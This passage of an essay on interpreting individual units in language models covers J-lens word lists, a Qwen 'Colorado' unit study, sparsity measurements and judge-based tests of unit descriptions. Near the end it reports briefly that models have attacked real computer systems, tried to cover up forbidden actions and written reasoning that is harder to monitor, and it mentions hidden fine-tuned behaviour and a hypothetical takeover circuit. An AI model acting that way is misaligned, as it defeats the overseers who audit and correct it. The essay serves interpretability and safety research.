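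The researchers also used the units' output vectors to steer models, adding a vector to the residual stream to change what a model writes. The units did about as well as trained methods. Steering this way skips the gate and up readings, since the researchers supply the vector whatever the passage is about. It therefore tests what a unit's output does, while detecting harmful text tests when the unit fires, and a unit could pass one test and fail the other. The "John" unit, for example, might be very good at making Llama write "John", but it would be a poor detector of hacking because, although it fires for a hacking tool, it would also fire for the evangelist.

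### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens produces a list of top words for any vector, even a random one, just as labelling by similarity always produces a label. A convincing top word is therefore weak evidence unless it predicts what happens when someone switches the unit off or adds its vector.

The vocabulary is also coarser than what a model represents. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can show "John" but not "John the Ripper", which takes several. An evangelist and a piece of software share only a name, so it is unclear whether the unit has contributed one concept or one word that serves for two. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* raised the same problem for units that fire on the word "bank". Calling the unit "John" is accurate if it contributes a word, but if it contributes information about who or what John is, the single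 word at the top of the list could conceal a mixture.

Testing the unit in other languages could help settle this. The evangelist is "Juan" in Spanish and "Jean" in French, but the software keeps its English name. If the unit fires for a question about the fourth Gospel in Spanish and −w also raises "Juan", the unit tracks more than the string "John". If it doesn't fire there but fires for any English "John", whoever it refers to, it tracks only the name.

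Some of what a unit adds may not correspond to any word. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for whatever can be made by adding together a few of the lens's word directions, and they report that most of the features a model represents lie outside it. Mowshowitz writes in *No Space Like J-Space* that suppressing the J-space harmed tasks that need abstraction, such as translation, but left most of the models' abilities intact and their writing coherent. So a good deal of processing, perhaps including much of grammar, does not depend on anything the lens can show. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's lists are mostly noise. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside reader, distinguishes the J-space from the space in which the model does its thinking, which researchers hope the J-space approximates.

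Because of these gaps, the true share of units that contribute two unrelated things could be higher than 1%. For example, if a unit adds "John" and also a signal that the sentence needs a singular verb, a list of words may show only "John". The share is likely to be most uncertain in the early layers.

### A detector, a forecast or an instruction?

Shone and Dunlap describe a unit as a "context-gated steering vector", which sounds more like an instruction that applies in certain circumstances than a detector. Instructions can't be false, even when they are unwise, so if the unit's firing just means "make 'John' likelier", it can't misfire, and by Harding's criteria the unit represents nothing.

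Millikan's approach to the frog gives a better answer. She would start with the later layers, which use the signal, and ask what had to be true for their response to help in the past. The model first learned to predict text, and raising the probability of "John" helps with that when "John" is about to appear. The firing would then have a single meaning, "'John' is coming", whether the text is about the Gospel or the password tool. It would be false if the text continued with "Matthew". Neander would look at what the unit is built to respond to, which might turn out to be an early guess of "John" or two separate sets of clues.

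A depletion unit's firing can also have a meaning of this kind. Subtracting "review" improves predictions if the earlier layers have made "review" too likely, so the firing could mean that "review" is less likely than those layers have made it. This interpretation fits less well for a model like this one, which was trained further after learning to predict text.

A single unit also doesn't determine the model's prediction by itself. If this one raises the score for "John" by 2 while others raise the score for "Matthew" by 3, the model will favour "Matthew", all else being equal. We can use the unit's output vector and the sign of its activation to work out which words its firing favours. To predict which passages will make it fire, we still need a description of its inputs that holds up on new text.

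## The "Colorado" unit in Qwen: predicting when a unit fires

In November 2026, Goodfire published a study in which Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tried to write descriptions of this kind for units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model from Alibaba. The study is a companion to Cammarata's essay. One of the model's units fires for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would look right nearly all the time, so a useful question about each test in the study is whether it would reveal that the description left out tornadoes.

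Tigges and colleagues list several ways units could have been hopeless to interpret. A unit might do nothing identifiable by itself, so that only groups of units or directions had meanings. It might take extreme values on inputs that no short description covers. Or its descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly it fires.

### Removing the weak activations

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer divides most of its feed-forward units into sets called experts, and a component called the router picks a few experts for each token. A shared expert is also always on. The chosen experts have 4,096 units in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 activations in each layer for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero.

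The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss is normally 2, it rises to 2.058, and the probability the model typically gives to the right token falls from 13.5% to 12.8%. The 320 units differ from token to token, so we can't expect the same result from permanently deleting 92% of the units.

An average can hide a large rise in loss on a few tokens. In this example, the average loss would rise by the same amount if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the loss on the other rose by 5.8, making the right token about 330 times less likely. Tigges and colleagues also discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably the small activations that occur when a gated unit's two readings are both negative. If reasoning suffers without them, some weak activations matter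 more than the average loss suggests.

Still, the result supports setting a high threshold when we interpret a unit. We can probably ignore a weak activation on "Utah". But Tigges and colleagues would have kept a strong activation on "tornado", so we can't use this test to determine what it means.

The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues did not change. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) included the shared expert's units and found that the model had kept about 18% of its active units, not 7.8%. This implies that the shared expert has about 500 units. When inneratom-ai ranked all the units together, it had to keep 12% of them to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

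inneratom-ai then measured how many units 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the four families of dense models, which have no router and use all their units for every token, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have many more units, so the number needed went up:

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Units needed per token | Increase |
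|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share is useful for judging whether most activations can be ignored. But anyone who wants to explain what the model did also needs to consider the number, and 286,000 firings are a lot to explain for one token, even if each has a good description.

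Some individual predictions need far fewer units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where six units, plus four that are always on, were enough. Removing all the other feed-forward units in the same six layers changed the model's probabilities by a median KL divergence of 0.053. With only two possible next words, a divergence of this size could mean that the likelier word's probability fell from 90% to about 78%. The model's other layers kept working normally, though, and many prompts remained unexplained.

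inneratom-ai also found that the router can make a unit look more selective than it is. The units in an expert receive only the tokens that the router sends there. If an expert receives mostly place names, a unit in it could look like a Colorado detector simply because it has to distinguish Colorado only from other places. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai ignored the router's choices and grouped the same tokens by similarity with a standard clustering method. The units then looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

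### Sorting firings into modes

To find out what a unit does when it fires, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier units drove its activation and which later units used its output. They then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes", which are sets of occasions on which the unit does the same job.

Suppose the Colorado unit fires on two passages with little in common, one about skiing near Denver and one about the state's senators. If units for American places drive both firings, and both firings affect the same later units, they belong to one mode. If units for storms drive the firing on "tornado", that firing belongs to another mode. This kind of evidence could settle whether the cat-and-car unit has one method or two.

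Most units had a single mode or one mode that accounted for far more of the unit's effect than the others. The rest had a few modes that mattered. Tigges and colleagues could make sense of these modes, and they accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

A mode that contributes little to a unit's total effect can still account for all of its effect in a particular passage. Suppose the Colorado unit fires 1,000 times, 980 times for Colorado and 20 times for tornadoes, with the same effect each time. The Colorado mode then accounts for 98% of the unit's total effect. But in a passage about a tornado, the tornado mode accounts for all of the unit's effect there, and someone who reads every firing as "Colorado" will be wrong about all 20 tornado firings.

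The unit's output is just as ambiguous to later layers if both modes are on the same pole, because the unit then adds the same thing to the residual stream whether it fires for a tornado or for Colorado. Later layers would have to use other active units, such as units for storms, to distinguish the two. Tigges and colleagues examined how the model separates meanings like these in two case studies.

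The unit may respond to both "Colorado" and "tornado" because of weather, since Colorado has tornadoes. The link could also be spelling, since both words end in "ado", as it was between "iy" and "diy" in Cammarata's example of recursive generalization. If the link is spelling, "avocado" and "desperado" might also activate the unit, but "hurricane" should not. If it is weather, "Kansas" and "hurricane" are more likely to activate it.

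Counting modes requires deciding how similar two firings must be to count as the same mode. Nearly every unit will have one mode if the standard is loose, but a strict standard will put Denver and the senators in separate modes. Tigges and colleagues therefore analysed random directions for comparison. In BERT, people had found patterns in the top sentences of random directions as often as in those of units. If random directions in Qwen had as few modes as units, a low count would not be evidence that units are special. There is some reason to expect them to have more, because a random direction mixes many units with different drivers.

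### Predicting firings from a description

Tigges and colleagues had AI research agents run experiments on units and write descriptions of them in ordinary language. They then asked another model, the judge, to use a description to predict whether the unit would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes this fairly easy, because it seldom contains anything close to what the unit responds to. Suppose the judge sees 100 passages on which the Colorado unit fires, 98 about Colorado and two about tornadoes, along with 100 on which it doesn't. Suppose also that two of those 100 mention another American state if they come from random text. A judge that followed each description perfectly would have these accuracies:

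| Description | Compared with random text | Compared with passages about other states |
|---|---|---|
| "Colorado and tornadoes" | 100% | 100% |
| "Colorado" | 99% | 99% |
| "American states" | 98% | 49% |

All three descriptions score well when tested against random text, even though one omits tornadoes and another is far too broad. Testing on passages about other states shows that the broad one is wrong, but only passages about tornadoes can reveal the omission. If ten firing passages were chosen at random, there would be an 82% chance that none was about a tornado.

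Near misses matter even more for a narrow concept. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's example of a unit that tracks a feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. The description "shopping" might predict when this unit fires well enough if the test used only random text. A fairer test would include passages in which the cheap purchase breaks, or in which it works but the buyer feels lucky rather than vindicated.

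Scores on this kind of test aren't always as high as the 95% for Qwen, however. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar test on a model designed to keep only its strongest activations. GPT-4o-mini described 100 units from the passages that activated them most, then used each description to classify ten new passages that activated the unit and ten that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time, 43% better than for an ordinary model with about the same loss. That puts the ordinary model at about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The Qwen test used a different model and better tools, and its passages may have been easier.

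If the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that make a unit fire and 5% of those that don't, and the unit fires on one passage in 1,000, the judge will wrongly predict about 50 firings for every real one. Predicting a firing from a passage also differs from learning something from the firing. A safety monitor, for example, has to infer from a firing that a text is harmful. At that task, the units that Shone and Dunlap selected usually did less well than trained classifiers.

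In a second test, the judge used the description to predict the unit's activations, token by token, in its high-activation range. Ablating a unit makes the model's own predictions worse, and substituting the simulated activations for the real ones undid 73% of the damage that could be undone in the test. This test improves on the correlation that OpenAI mostly used in 2023, because it gives more weight to activations that the model depends on.

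The 73% is a share of the most loss the test could recover, which can be less than the total loss caused by ablation. Suppose ablating a unit raises the loss by 0.010, and the test could undo at most 0.008 of that. Recovering 73% then means undoing about 0.0058, or 58% of the total. The figure also covers only high activations. Tigges and colleagues found that stronger firings are easier to describe precisely, so the descriptions presumably do worse at lower values. If the judge simulates a unit only where it is highly active, false alarms on other text don't count either. The missing tornadoes would hardly be noticeable in this figure, because a mode that supplies 2% of a unit's effect would lower the recovery by only about two percentage points, while the descriptions fail to recover 27%.

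The descriptions also guided the writing of new text that made units fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that they capture something that drives the units, because 100 tokens picked at random from similar text would have had only about a 1 in 100 million chance of beating the whole corpus. But a description can pass this test by capturing just one of a unit's modes. A writer who didn't know about the tornadoes could fill a paragraph with Denver, Boulder and the Rocky Mountains, and might well beat the corpus.

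### Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B

The best-known figure in this debate comes from Cammarata's audit of a different model, the dense Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary.

The estimate depends on both the threshold and how deep in the network the units are. In Cammarata's experience, weak activations mostly bring in more related things and seldom make a unit illegible. When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely, considering only strong activations, the share was nearer 97%. But the standard there was that a unit should not be an arbitrary mixture, so a unit with two related functions would pass.

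Tigges and colleagues' result sounds similar but is numerically weaker, since "most units" could mean 60%. They also sorted firings by what causes them and what uses them, whereas the 90% figure is a judgement about units' jobs. The audit, like the GPT-2 XL count, would be more convincing with a blind comparison against random directions. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

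### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose, also said the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz calls the work an important update that is "in some ways overstated".

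Part of the disagreement is about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five standards that researchers use for calling a unit monosemantic, and points out that the same unit can meet one and fail another. The Colorado unit is a good example:

| Standard | How the Colorado unit might do |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | Fails, unless Colorado and tornadoes count as related |
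| It reliably detects a particular concept | May pass for Colorado if the threshold is high |
| A short description covers its behaviour | Passes with "Colorado and, rarely, tornadoes" |
| It plays a single causal role | Fails if each mode has its own role |
| Nobody can split it into smaller components | Fails, since its firings divide into two modes |

Tigges and colleagues argue that whether a unit is monosemantic depends on what one counts as a single concept, so they prefer to ask what the unit computes. Cammarata cares more about why things share a unit, and would treat a unit that means two or three things as one unit with a few grouped meanings.

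That is a reasonable reply from someone who wants to know how networks learn, but it doesn't help someone who has to interpret a particular firing. If a unit fires for both "diy" and "do it yourself", confusing the two does no harm. But if a unit fires for two loosely related things, someone using it to monitor for one of them needs to know which is present. Researchers could avoid much of the argument by reporting the modes and how often each occurs, and letting readers decide whether they count as one meaning.

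### Combinations and unfamiliar texts

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every unit had a clear main meaning. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a unit does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately odd example, a unit for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a unit for socks. Nobody would discover this by studying the two units separately, and a million units form about 500 billion pairs.

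Cammarata expects a network's size to make it easier to understand, because each unit's explanation has to fit the explanations of the units around it, like the words in a crossword. Understanding the whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the part one cares about. On this view, researchers shouldn't start by searching for a "deception" unit, because the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers can't know before they look.

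Tracing circuits partly answers Nanda's objection. If a later unit responds only when the pointed-object unit and the socks unit fire together, both will appear among its drivers. But researchers will see this only if the texts they study include a passage where both units fire. Hindustan Times also questions whether the approach will work for the millions of units in frontier models, though Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

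*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) mainly concerns the choice of texts. People want to interpret models partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen. Descriptions that work on familiar text may not work there, just as unit 221 in BERT seemed to detect songs only in sentences from Quora.

testingthewaters suggests several harder kinds of text. One is a randomly generated puzzle whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt. Others are gibberish, the rare tokens that make some models behave strangely, and prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. System prompts and the documents that developers use to shape a model's character also belong on the list, since training may have given them special weight. A very large corpus doesn't remove the need for such tests. Among 10 billion tokens, a mode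 that occurs once in a billion should appear about ten times, but only if the corpus contains the kind of text that triggers it.

testingthewaters also proposes asking whether an explanation tells us more about what a model will do than simply reading the prompt would. The detection test can't show this. If the judge can tell from a passage about Denver that the Colorado unit will fire, the firing tells a reader nothing new about the passage. It becomes informative when the text doesn't mention Colorado, for instance if the model has worked out that an unnamed state is Colorado and is about to use that in its answer. A fair test of descriptions should therefore include cases in which the model has inferred the concept rather than read it.

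### Is a complete account necessary?

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities partly because some of a model's thinking doesn't appear in the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim to fully understand how models work by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable.

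The need has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they can try to find out without explaining every unit.

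Nanda's own team had made a similar move before Cammarata's essay appeared. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for developing AI safely, and measuring progress with experiments. None of this refutes Tigges and colleagues, since a team can give up on a complete account and still find single units useful.

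Shone and Dunlap, for example, compared each unit in a model before and after further training (fine-tuning). The changes helped an auditor find behaviour that the fine-tuning had hidden. They also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. For work like this, even a partial description of a unit can suggest where to look, and the auditor can then test the model's behaviour directly.
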